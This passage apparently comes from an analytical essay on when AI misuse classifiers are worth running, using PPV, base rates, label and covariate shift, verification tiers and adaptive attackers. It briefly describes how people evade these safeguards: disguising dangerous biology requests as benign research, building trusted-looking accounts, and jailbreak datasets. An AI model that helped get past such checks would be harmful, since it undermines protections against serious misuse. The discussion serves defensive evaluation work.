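| Temperature scaling | 4 | 8 |
| Contextual calibration | 5 | 2 |
| Batch calibration | 0 | 5 |

Most of the improvements were small, and some corrections made the error much larger. Contextual calibration raised MD-Judge's error on answers from 11.4 to 33.3 points. No method brought any model's average error below 10 points.

Newer models and methods have lower calibration errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting the label directly. Its calibration error was 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard model. But Lek and colleagues turn its scores into probabilities by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, which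 is far from true of ordinary traffic.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the six main general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

The verdicts stayed the same because those models choose whichever label is more probable, which amounts to a cutoff of 0.5. With a lower cutoff, temperature scaling can change many verdicts. A constant of 2 turns a score of 0.1% into 3.1%, so an operator who kept the cutoff at 1% would start blocking requests that used to score well below it. If the operator picks the best cutoff on labelled traffic after scaling, temperature scaling doesn't change the verdicts, because it leaves the requests in the same order.

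### Why an average error can't settle the question

Hu's results show that calibration error is a poor indicator of whether a model is worth running. The last column of the table below applies each model's error rates to traffic in which 0.1% of requests are harmful.

| Model | Calibration error (points) | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | PPV at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
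| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.9 | 20.8% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 14.6 | 24.9% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 7.5% | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.1% |

At a t of 1%, only gpt-4.1-mini beats allow-all, although two of the other models have a lower calibration error than it does. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranks, yet it misses more than half of the harmful items. Some of the harmless items look harmful, so all five models would probably flag fewer harmless requests in ordinary use. That could raise every PPV, but it wouldn't make calibration error a better guide to which models beat allow-all.

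One problem is that the average covers all requests, while PPV depends only on the flagged ones. For example, two invented classifiers each use a cutoff of 0.5 on a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Classifier B flags the same requests as the classifier in the running example.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 1,000, all scoring 0.99 | 10,890, all scoring 0.9 |
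| Score of every other request | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Calibration error | 0.1 points | 31 points |
| PPV | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Net benefit per million at t = 1% | −5 | 799 |

Classifier A is almost perfectly calibrated on average, because nearly all the requests it scores are harmless and get suitably low scores. Its scores for the requests it flags are far too high, but those requests are only 0.1% of the traffic. Classifier B is well worth running even though its scores are very badly calibrated.

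If a classifier's average error is e and it flags a share s of requests, the average score of the flagged requests can differ from PPV by up to e/s. An average error of 1 percentage point is therefore compatible with any PPV when the classifier flags 1% of requests.

Grouping scores to measure calibration can also hide errors near the cutoff. Even *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a guard trained specifically to output calibrated estimates of risk, reports a calibration error based on ten equal-width groups. The lowest group contains every score from 0% to 10%, so an operator with a t of 1% would find requests to allow and requests to block in the same group. Suppose half the requests score 0.5% but 5% of them are harmful, while the other half score 5% but only 0.5% of them are harmful. The average score and the average rate of harm are both 2.75%, so the calibration error is zero. With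 the cutoff at 1%, however, PPV is 0.5% and the false omission rate is 5%, so the classifier is worse than both defaults.

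## What happens when only the base rate of misuse changes

The two conditions for running a classifier follow from algebra, so they hold in every deployment context. But a PPV, false omission rate or calibration measured in one context may be wrong in another, even if the classifier gives every request the same score in both. For example, an operator might switch the classifier on because a developer's PPV of 8.3% is above a t of 1%. That is the right comparison, but the PPV was measured on another service's data and may be wrong for the operator's service.

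The simplest way for two contexts to differ is label shift, in which the share of harmful requests changes but the distribution of scores within each class, harmful and harmless, stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treats the label as a cause and the features as its effects. A disease produces the same symptoms in every hospital, but some hospitals see more of it. For an AI service, this means that malicious users write the same kinds of requests everywhere, as do honest users, and only the proportions vary. The detection rate and the false positive rate at each cutoff then stay the same, and so does the AUC.

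If a news story brought a chatbot ten times as many fraudsters of the usual kind, the change would be close to a pure label shift. Moving a classifier from a consumer app to a biology platform would change more than the base rate, because harmless requests there also look more alarming, which raises the false positive rate. Label shift is still a useful starting point because the operator can calculate everything from the two error rates and the new base rate.

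### The range of base rates in which a classifier helps

Write odds(x) for x/(1 − x). A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is the miss rate divided by the true negative rate. The two conditions therefore become:

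PPV > t when odds(π) × d/f > odds(t)

False omission rate < t when odds(π) × (1 − d)/(1 − f) < odds(t)

Solving both for the base rate gives the range in which a fixed classifier beats both allow-all and block-all:

odds(t) ÷ (d/f) < odds(π) < odds(t) ÷ [(1 − d)/(1 − f)]

The classifier in the running example has a positive likelihood ratio of 90 and a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.101. If t is 1%, odds(t) is 1/99, so the classifier is worth running only when odds(π) is between 0.000112 and 0.1, which corresponds to a base rate between about 0.011% and 9.1%.

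| Detection rate | False positive rate | t | Lowest useful base rate | Highest useful base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.98% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.011% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.12% | 52% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0011% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 0.010% | 50% |

Changing t moves the range of useful odds up or down, but for this classifier the highest useful odds are always 891 times the lowest. That ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one.

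The last two rows show that which errors are most worth reducing depends on the base rate. Cutting false positives tenfold makes the classifier useful at base rates a tenth as high, but barely moves the upper limit. Cutting misses tenfold raises the upper limit but barely moves the lower one. A developer selling to ordinary consumer services should therefore work mostly on false positives, and one whose customers see a lot of abuse should work mostly on misses.

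### One classifier in three contexts

Suppose a company runs the classifier on requests from a consumer app, an API used by businesses, and a group of accounts it has already warned about abuse. In all three contexts, t is 1%. The base rates are invented, and net benefit is per million requests.

| | Consumer app | Business API | Warned accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 20% |
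| PPV | 0.9% | 8.3% | 95.7% |
| False omission rate | 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Net benefit of allow-all | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit of the classifier | −11 | **799** | 179,919 |
| Net benefit of block-all | −10,000 | −9,091 | **191,919** |

Each of the three policies is best in one setting. In the consumer app, the classifier stops 90 harmful requests per million but blocks 9,999 harmless ones. That is slightly too many, so allowing everything is better, though a modest error in the base rate could reverse this result. Judged by PPV alone, the classifier does best among the warned accounts. But one in 40 of the requests it lets through there is harmful, which is above the t of 1%, so the company should block those as well. In practice, that means suspending the accounts.

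Accuracy gives little hint of any of this. It is 99.0% in the first two contexts and 97.2% in the third.

The example assumes that the base rate depends only on the users, but it can also depend on the policy. If the company banned the accounts behind 90% of the harmful API requests, the base rate there would fall to about 0.01%, and the classifier would do slightly worse than allowing everything. Switching it off might still be a mistake, because attackers could return once they learned that nothing was stopping them. A fair comparison uses the base rate with the classifier on to evaluate the classifier, and the base rate expected with it off to evaluate allowing everything.

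*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for systems that interrupt a call when the caller may be an AI-generated impostor. It assumes 100,000 interactions and a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of honest interactions alone, which gives it the same error rates as the running example.

| Base rate of attacks | Honest interactions left alone | Attacks stopped | Honest interactions interrupted | Precision (PPV) |
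|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the defence's false positive rate must be ten times lower to keep the same precision. Ho and colleagues point out that a detector's AUC is the same at every base rate.

Ho and colleagues advise reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for types of requested action with different base rates. They also suggest checking only high-value moments, such as a request to transfer money, because attacks make up a larger share of those. This raises precision but allows everything in all other calls, so it makes sense only if the base rate among those calls is below the lower limit of the useful range. Ho and colleagues don't set a threshold, but they observe that the acceptable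 precision depends on the burden an intervention imposes and what it prevents. A callback before a large transfer, they note, may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. At a t of 1%, only the last row of their table falls short of the threshold. At 10%, the second row does too.

### Correcting the scores

An operator who has scores, and not just flags, can adapt the classifier to a new base rate without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are the odds of the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which depends only on how common that score is among harmful and harmless requests. Under label shift the likelihood ratio stays the same, so the operator only needs to replace the old prior odds with the new ones:

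new odds = old odds × odds(new π) / odds(old π)

A request that scored 10% in a context where the base rate was 0.1% had odds of 1/9 of being harmful. If the base rate rises to 1%, the prior odds rise from 1/999 to 1/99, a factor of about 10.1. The request's odds rise by the same factor, to 1.12, so it now has a 53% chance of being harmful, though neither its wording nor the classifier has changed.

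*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Charles Elkan, 2001) and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker, 2002) both derive this correction. It matters a great deal for classifiers whose scores assume that half of all texts are harmful, such as LLaDA-Guard. Even if such scores were exactly right on balanced traffic, a score of 90% would mean a 0.9% chance of harm at a base rate of 0.1%. An operator with a t of 1% would need a cutoff of about 91%.

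Moving the cutoff has the same effect as correcting every score. If the scores are true probabilities at a base rate of 0.1% and t is 1%, the right cutoff on the original scale is 9.2% when the base rate falls to 0.01%, and 0.004% when it rises to 20%. Scores that were moderately calibrated at the old base rate are still moderately calibrated at the new one after correction, so a classifier that applies the cutoff t to them again does at least as well as both defaults, in expectation.

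That guarantee requires the original scores to be calibrated. If a classifier assigns a 10% probability of harm to requests that are harmful 2% of the time, the correction carries that error over to the new context. The correction also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which may be hard to get when misuse is rare.

Many systems return only a yes-or-no flag. An operator can still recalculate PPV and the false omission rate from the new base rate, and use them to decide whether to run the classifier, allow everything or block everything. But recalculating can't move individual requests between the flagged and unflagged groups, because every flagged request looks the same. The table shows the resulting loss in the three contexts above, again at a t of 1%. The strict cutoff is the one from the earlier comparison, and the loose one is invented for this table.

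| Cutoff | Detection rate | False positive rate | Net benefit, consumer app | Net benefit, business API | Net benefit, warned accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.01% | **29** | 299 | 59,999 |
| Original | 90% | 1% | −11 | **799** | 179,919 |
| Loose | 99% | 20% | −1,921 | −1,028 | **196,384** |

If the company can see the scores, the classifier is useful everywhere. The strict cutoff beats allowing everything in the consumer app, and the loose cutoff beats blocking everything among the warned accounts. If the developer has fixed the cutoff at its original value and shares only the flags, the company does best to ignore the classifier in both cases.

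### Pooled traffic can hide two failures

A company that tests its classifier on all its traffic at once can get a good result that holds in none of its services. Hoessly gives a medical example with men and women that works equally well for two deployment contexts. Each context has 50 requests, the classifier scores every request 0.8 or 0.2, and t is 50%.

| Context | Score | Requests | Truly harmful | Score corrected for the context's base rate |
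|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 40% | 43% |
| A | 0.2 | 40 | 10% | 5% |
| B | 0.8 | 40 | 90% | 95% |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 60% | 57% |

On the pooled traffic, the scores are moderately calibrated. Of the 50 requests that score 0.8, 40 are harmful, and of the 50 that score 0.2, 10 are. The classifier has a net benefit of 30 per 100 requests, and both defaults have a net benefit of zero.

In context A, however, only 40% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the classifier does worse than allowing everything. In context B, 60% of the unflagged requests are harmful, so it does worse than blocking everything. Knowing a request's context is therefore more useful here than knowing the classifier's output. A company that dropped the classifier, allowed everything in A and blocked everything in B would have a net benefit of 34.

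The difference in base rates, 16% in A and 84% in B, explains most of the failure. The last column shows the scores after correcting for this difference, by multiplying the odds of each score by the ratio of the context's prior odds to the pooled prior odds. The corrected scores aren't exact, because the classifier's error rates also differ between contexts. It detects 50% of harmful requests and flags 14% of harmless ones in A, compared with 86% and 50% in B. But both corrected scores are correctly below 50% in A and above 50% in B, so an operator who used them would allow everything in A and block everything in B.

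A difference in base rates alone can produce the same result, at thresholds more typical of serious misuse. Suppose that 99% of a company's traffic comes from the consumer app in the earlier example, 1% comes from the warned accounts, and t is 1%. The pooled base rate is 0.21%, the PPV is 16% and the false omission rate is 0.02%, so the classifier easily passes both tests. Its net benefit is 1,788 per million requests. But using the classifier is the wrong policy in both places. Allowing everything in the app and blocking everything from the warned accounts would raise net benefit to 1,919.

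### Separate cutoffs and verified users

The remedy is to give each context its own cutoff, so that blocking can start at the same probability of harm in every context. The same words may then get an answer in one context and a refusal in another, which can look unfair. But a single cutoff on the raw score also treats people unequally, because it blocks requests in a low-risk context that are much less likely to be harmful than some it allows in a high-risk one.

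Under label shift, setting a separate cutoff for each context works as well as training a separate classifier for each. The likelihood ratios are the same everywhere, so the best possible classifier ranks requests in the same order in every context. Training a new classifier for one context helps if users there phrase things differently, or if the existing classifier isn't very good.

AI companies have started to separate contexts by checking who their users are. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while security professionals who qualify get classifiers that block less. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

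| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

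Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier. It still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. On its API and on Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns tiers by workspace or by role, and Anthropic advises companies to keep the tiers separate and to give most employees no tier at all. A deployment context can therefore be a single team within a company.

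Biologists have a similar route. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with more permissive safeguards for biology. OpenAI has a special access programme for selected institutions that hold service agreements with it. After OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, its models may give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

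Verification should lower the base rate. If it lowered the rate among people asking about professional biology from 0.1% to below 0.011%, the classifier in the running example would be worse than allow-all at a t of 1%. Neither company has published base rates for verified and unverified users, so outsiders can't check whether or how much the programmes lower the rate. Verification also changes the mix of harmless requests, so this is not a pure label shift. Penetration testers write many harmless requests that look just like attacks, and a classifier trained on ordinary traffic would flag a far larger share of these than of ordinary harmless requests.

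Even without a formal programme, a company can use what it knows about an account. Anthropic is refining the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by using "a range of account trust signals", though its help page doesn't list them. In principle, such a signal works like the prior correction, applied to one account at a time. Suppose honest users are 20 times as likely as malicious ones to have a certain kind of account history. If a request with a 10% chance of being harmful comes from such an account, the odds that it is harmful fall from 1/9 to 1/180, a probability of about 0.6%. At a t of 1%, the company should answer it.

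Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the signal and the score are independent among harmful requests and also among harmless ones. A patient attacker may build a respectable account and also phrase dangerous requests like a professional, in which case the company would count the same deception twice as evidence of innocence. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Trust signals are probably more reliable for correcting everyday false positives than for clearing the few requests that could contribute to a catastrophe.

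### The threshold can change along with the base rate

Separating users by context usually changes t as well as π. A professional can lose a day's work to a needless block that would only mildly annoy a student, which raises C and therefore t. But a malicious person inside a verified laboratory has equipment and colleagues that most attackers lack, which raises B and lowers t.

A more capable model also lowers t, as with Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity. In biology, Anthropic gives Opus 5 much the same safeguards as the older Opus 4.8, but it gives the more capable Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

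Dividing the range of useful base rates by odds(t) shows how the two changes combine:

f/d < odds(π) / odds(t) < (1 − f)/(1 − d)

For the classifier in the running example, the ratio in the middle must be between 1/90 and 9.9. Only this ratio matters, so two changes can cancel out. If verification cuts the odds of misuse tenfold, but verified users get a model that makes each harmful request ten times as damaging, odds(t) also falls tenfold and the ratio doesn't change. The company should then keep the same policy, with the same cutoff on the original scores. This is one reason a company might reasonably keep a classifier running for verified users, even if very few of them mean harm.

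Some evidence about C comes from models that differ only in their safeguards, such as Fable 5.2 and its version for vetted organisations, Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point loss is an average over the whole benchmark, and the loss could be much larger for a virologist.

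### Evaluating a classifier over a range of base rates

Operators rarely know their base rate exactly. If they have to commit to one policy and one cutoff, they can simply use their best estimate of it, because net benefit is a straight line in π:

NB = dπ − f(1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

The expected net benefit therefore depends only on the mean of the possible base rates. Someone who thinks that 0.001% and 0.2% are equally likely should choose as if the base rate were about 0.1%. The classifier in the running example would lose 92 per million at the lower rate and gain 1,699 at the higher one, for an average gain of about 800. The net benefit of block-all also changes linearly with the base rate, so the mean is enough to compare all three policies.

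A developer who sells one classifier to many customers has a different problem, since each customer may learn its own base rate and adjust the cutoff to match. Flores, Smith and colleagues designed their method for a situation like this. For a single known base rate, they reweight the test cases so that positive ones make up the right share, correct the scores by the odds formula, apply the threshold and calculate net benefit. If the base rate is unknown, they average performance, weighted by the costs of error, over base rates between a lower and an upper bound. The result is an adjusted version of log loss.

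An operator with one base rate and one t needs accurate scores only around the cutoff. Flores and colleagues argue that if the base rate might be anywhere in a range, the scores must be calibrated throughout the corresponding band of cutoffs. Suppose a developer calibrated its scores at a base rate of 0.1%, and its customers all have a t of 1% but base rates from 0.01% to 1%. Their cutoffs on the original scale then run from 9.2% down to 0.1%, so errors among scores of 50% or more don't matter to any of these customers.

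The average is a sensible way to choose which classifier to build or buy, but it is less useful for deciding whether to run one in a particular place. It is calculated as if every operator corrects the scores, so a company that leaves the cutoff where the developer set it will do worse than the average suggests. The average can also hide a loss. With its cutoff fixed, the classifier in the running example has net benefits of −11, 799 and 8,900 per million at base rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The average is 3,229, nearly all of it from the context with the most misuse, and it gives no sign that allowing everything is the better policy for the consumer app, where the base rate is 0.01%. A plot of each policy's net benefit against the base rate would be more useful to that app's operator, because it shows that the classifier beats allowing everything only above 0.011% and does worse than blocking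 everything above 9.1%.

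## What happens when the requests themselves change too

Pure label shift is rare, because whatever changes the base rate usually changes the requests too. Honest users of a chemistry platform ask harder questions than honest users of a consumer app, and people who want to misuse a model learn what its classifiers stop. The prior correction relies on the old error rates, so either change can make it wrong.

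### Harmless requests get harder

The false positive rate of the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers varied widely between kinds of chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained this version to block information about chemical weapons and chose the cutoffs using WildChat and a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The table shows the share of requests that the classifiers blocked, and the range of base rates in which a classifier with that false positive rate would beat both defaults at a t of 1%. The ranges assume a detection rate of 90%, which Sharma and colleagues did not measure on these data.

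| Requests | Blocked | Useful base rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% | 0.004% to 9.1% |
| MMLU chemistry (school and university exam questions) | 1.50% | 0.017% to 9.0% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% | 0.038% to 8.9% |
| GPQA chemistry (graduate-level questions) | 26.05% | 0.29% to 7.0% |

The first and third figures leave out requests the model would have refused anyway. A classifier worth running in a consumer app where one request in 10,000 is harmful would be worth running among graduate chemists only if harmful requests were about 29 times as common there.

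The prior correction doesn't account for a change in the false positive rate. Suppose an operator moves a classifier with a 1% false positive rate to a platform for chemists, where the base rate is 0.2%. The correction gives a PPV of 15% and a net benefit of 1,699 per million requests. If the false positive rate on the platform is 26%, the PPV is 0.7% and the net benefit is −821, so allowing everything would be better.

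Sharma and colleagues think the classifier didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both exams at the same level of robustness, which supports that explanation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic, reports that the later system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the original's. But that rate is an average over all users, so it could be low even if the system served chemists poorly. If one query in 1,000 were graduate-level chemistry and the system still refused 26% of those, they would account for only 0.026 percentage points of the refusal rate.

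An operator can get a better estimate by reweighting test results to match the new users. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for features associated with larger errors, such as question difficulty here. If a tenth of a platform's questions resemble GPQA and the rest resemble MMLU, the expected false positive rate is about 4%. The estimate will go out of date because honest users' requests also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless queries, all from February to December 2023, so that developers can train detectors on earlier requests and test them on later ones.

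### People who misuse the system adapt

A serious objection to borrowing net benefit from medicine is that attackers, unlike diseases, try to avoid detection. A detection rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore be too high for this year's.

Detection varies a lot even when nobody is trying to evade it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added harmful items from ten categories, one category at a time, to traffic that Llama Guard 3 was screening. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of these items, depending on the category. A shift in what people ask for could therefore lower detection considerably, and deliberate evasion could lower it further.

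How much this matters depends on t. For a base rate of 0.1%, the table shows how far detection can fall before a classifier with a 1% false positive rate does worse than either allowing everything or blocking everything.

| t | Default to beat | Lowest useful detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Allow-all | 53% |
| 1% | Allow-all | 10% |
| 0.05% | Block-all | 51% |
| 0.02% | Block-all | 80% |

An operator with a t of 1% can lose most of the original 90% and still do better with the classifier than without it. For the most dangerous subjects, where t may be below the base rate, a much smaller drop makes blocking everything the better policy.

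The prior correction can make matters worse if the operator estimates the base rate from the number of flags. Suppose the detection rate falls from 90% to 45% while the base rate stays at 0.1%. An operator who still assumes 90% detection will see fewer flags and conclude that misuse has halved. Correcting for this imaginary fall lowers every score, so the classifier catches even less. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of how to estimate the share of toxic comments on social media, Wu and Resnick (2024) warn that assuming fixed score distributions for each class amplifies any change in the scores and can even produce estimates of 0% or 100%.

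The requests that get past a classifier may be more dangerous than those it catches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people. If the missed requests are more dangerous, an operator should base B, the gain from blocking a harmful request, only on the requests the classifier catches.

B also depends on what people do after a block. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning risky experiments with bird flu used only the company's weakest models, because classifiers guarded the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weakest models gave limited help, so the classifiers probably averted a good part of the harm. In another case, a platform serving virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so blocking them may have averted very little. Even when attackers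 get past the classifiers, some of the answers they get will be poor. Anthropic found that some ways of getting around its classifiers cut the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to as little as 32%.

A detection rate measured against people paid to beat the classifier is a better guide to its performance in use than one from a fixed test set, although real attackers may have more time and stronger motives.

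### Counting requests or counting users

Calculating net benefit per request means counting each harmful request as a separate harm. But a person who needs only one answer can keep asking until a request gets through, and a complicated project may require dozens of answers. The table is based on a 90% detection rate and the unrealistic assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of success.

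| What the malicious user needs | Requests blocked | Chance that the user succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with one attempt | 90% | 10% |
| One answer, with ten attempts | 90% | 65% |
| Ten answers, with one attempt at each | 90% | One in ten billion |

Although the classifier performs equally well per request in all three rows, it protects poorly against a persistent user who needs one answer and very well against a user who needs all ten. Real cases fall in between, because people can retry each step of a long project.

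Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that classifiers are most useful against long projects. They assume that a user completes each step 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume, based on their most successful tester, that an attacker facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of getting full help at each step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail. This lowers the chance of completing each step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps of a project from about 8% to about two in a million. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps aren't independent and that users can recover from errors by asking again.

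Rates per query have the same weakness in safety tests. Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its newer system, or 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate would halve if the testers sent twice as many hopeless queries. The 1,700 hours of testing are a better guide to how long a determined person might need to find a vulnerability.

The obvious response to persistence is to suspend accounts. If an operator suspends an account at its third flag, the attacker who needs one answer succeeds 27% of the time instead of 65%. But honest users would be suspended too. With a 1% false positive rate, about 8% of them would reach three flags within 100 requests, and a chemist whose questions set off the classifier 26% of the time would reach three after about 12 requests. Suspension is also harsher than blocking one request, so it has a higher t, and the relevant PPV is the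 share of suspended accounts, not flagged requests, that are malicious. A ban also may not last. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, its operator was back within days.

### The same words from different senders

A question about growing a virus may be routine from a vaccine laboratory and worrying from an anonymous account, even if the wording is identical. A classifier that reads only the text has to give both the same score. If the true probability of harm is 0.01% for the laboratory and 2% for the anonymous account, that score must be wrong for at least one of them.

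Label shift also changes the probability of harm behind a given text, but it multiplies the odds for every text by the same factor, which is why the prior correction works. When the meaning of requests changes, the factor differs from text to text, as in this invented example:

| Request | Harmful from anonymous accounts | Harmful from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| How to grow a pathogen | 2% | 0.01% |
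| How to hide an experiment's purpose from a safety board | 2% | 5% |

A text classifier calibrated on the anonymous accounts scores both requests at 2%. If t is 1%, the operator should answer the laboratory's question about growing a pathogen and block its question about the safety board. No correction or cutoff can separate the two requests, because their scores are equal, so the classifier needs information about the sender.

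Anthropic's misuse report describes a real request of this kind. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how certain poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade immunity. It doesn't say that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and even a scientist may not know what the work is for. Most researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An operator checking flagged requests may therefore be unable to tell which were harmful, however long it investigates.

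A classifier that can't separate some harmful requests from benign ones can still separate enough of the others to beat both allowing everything and blocking everything. Anthropic's conclusion that in highly technical dual-use subjects "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But it is right about requests that differ only in who sends them. For those, a trusted-user programme supplies the missing information about the sender, and Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users.

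### When the probability of harm stays the same

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of requests that leaves the probability of harm given any particular request unchanged. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that whether to expect it depends on what causes what. Age and cholesterol help cause future heart attacks, so a hospital with older patients has more heart attacks, but the risk for a patient of a given age and cholesterol level stays the same. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, which produces label shift: the disease becomes more or less common, but symptoms stay equally likely among patients who have it and among those who don't. If a third factor causes both the features and the outcome, the probability of the outcome given the features may change, and so may the probability of the features given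 the outcome.

| Type of change | What stays the same | Does the prior correction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Detection and false positive rates | Yes |
| Covariate shift | Probability of harm given the request | No, it changes probabilities that were already right |
| Change in a common cause | Neither | Not reliably |

Which row applies to a content classifier depends partly on what the operator counts as harmful. If a request is harmful because it belongs to a forbidden category, regardless of who sends it, the text alone determines the label and every change in the mix of requests is a covariate shift. If a request is harmful because it contributes to real harm, the sender's intentions and circumstances affect both the wording and the consequences, so the last row is probably the most realistic.

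Applying the prior correction to a covariate shift can cause serious errors. Suppose a request has a true 5% chance of being harmful, and the base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% only because more people are asking about cooking. The request is still 5% likely to be harmful, but the correction would lower its score to about 0.5%, so an operator with a threshold t of 1% would allow it instead of blocking it.

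A score equal to the true probability for each request stays calibrated whatever the mix of requests, but a moderately calibrated score may not. Wu and Resnick show why with two kinds of text that receive the same score. Say both score 2%, but one is harmful 0.5% of the time and the other 3.5%. If they are equally common, the score is calibrated. If the safer kind makes up 90% of such texts in another context, only 0.8% of them are harmful there, and an operator with a t of 1% should stop blocking at that score. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) makes the same point about models that predict quantities. A model calibrated for each individual input stays calibrated after a covariate shift, but one calibrated only on average may not. Calibration for each input is close to the strong calibration that Van Calster and colleagues called utopian,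 so most operators will have to recalibrate on local data or choose a classifier developed on similar traffic. In medicine, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that models trained on patients similar to the target group often had both better calibration and higher net benefit.

Van Amsterdam tested the causal account on 1,170 validation studies of heart disease models. As predicted, models that forecast an outcome varied more than diagnostic ones in how well they separated patients. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so this is weak evidence. His advice on reading such comparisons is still useful. If both calibration and error rates stay the same in a new context, the two contexts probably weren't different enough to test anything. If only one changes, there is some reason to trust the one that stayed the same.

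### Planning for the worst case

An operator who can't put probabilities on these changes might choose the policy that does best in the worst case. The table compares the three policies' losses per million requests in three invented situations, with t at 1%. Each missed harmful request counts as 1 and each blocked harmless one as 1/99. Regret is a policy's extra loss compared with the best policy for that situation.

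| Situation | Allow-all | Classifier | Block-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested: base rate 0.1%, detection 90%, false positives 1% | 1,000 | **201** | 10,091 |
| Harder harmless requests: false positives 26% | **1,000** | 2,724 | 10,091 |
| More misuse, better disguised: base rate 2%, detection 40% | 20,000 | 12,099 | **9,899** |
| Worst loss | 20,000 | 12,099 | **10,091** |
| Largest regret | 10,101 | **2,200** | 9,890 |

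An operator who minimises the worst loss will block everything, although that policy has by far the highest loss in two of the three situations. Blocking everything has a lower average loss than the classifier only if the third situation is at least 77% likely. The operator's choice also depends heavily on which situations they think to include. Without the third, they would allow everything.

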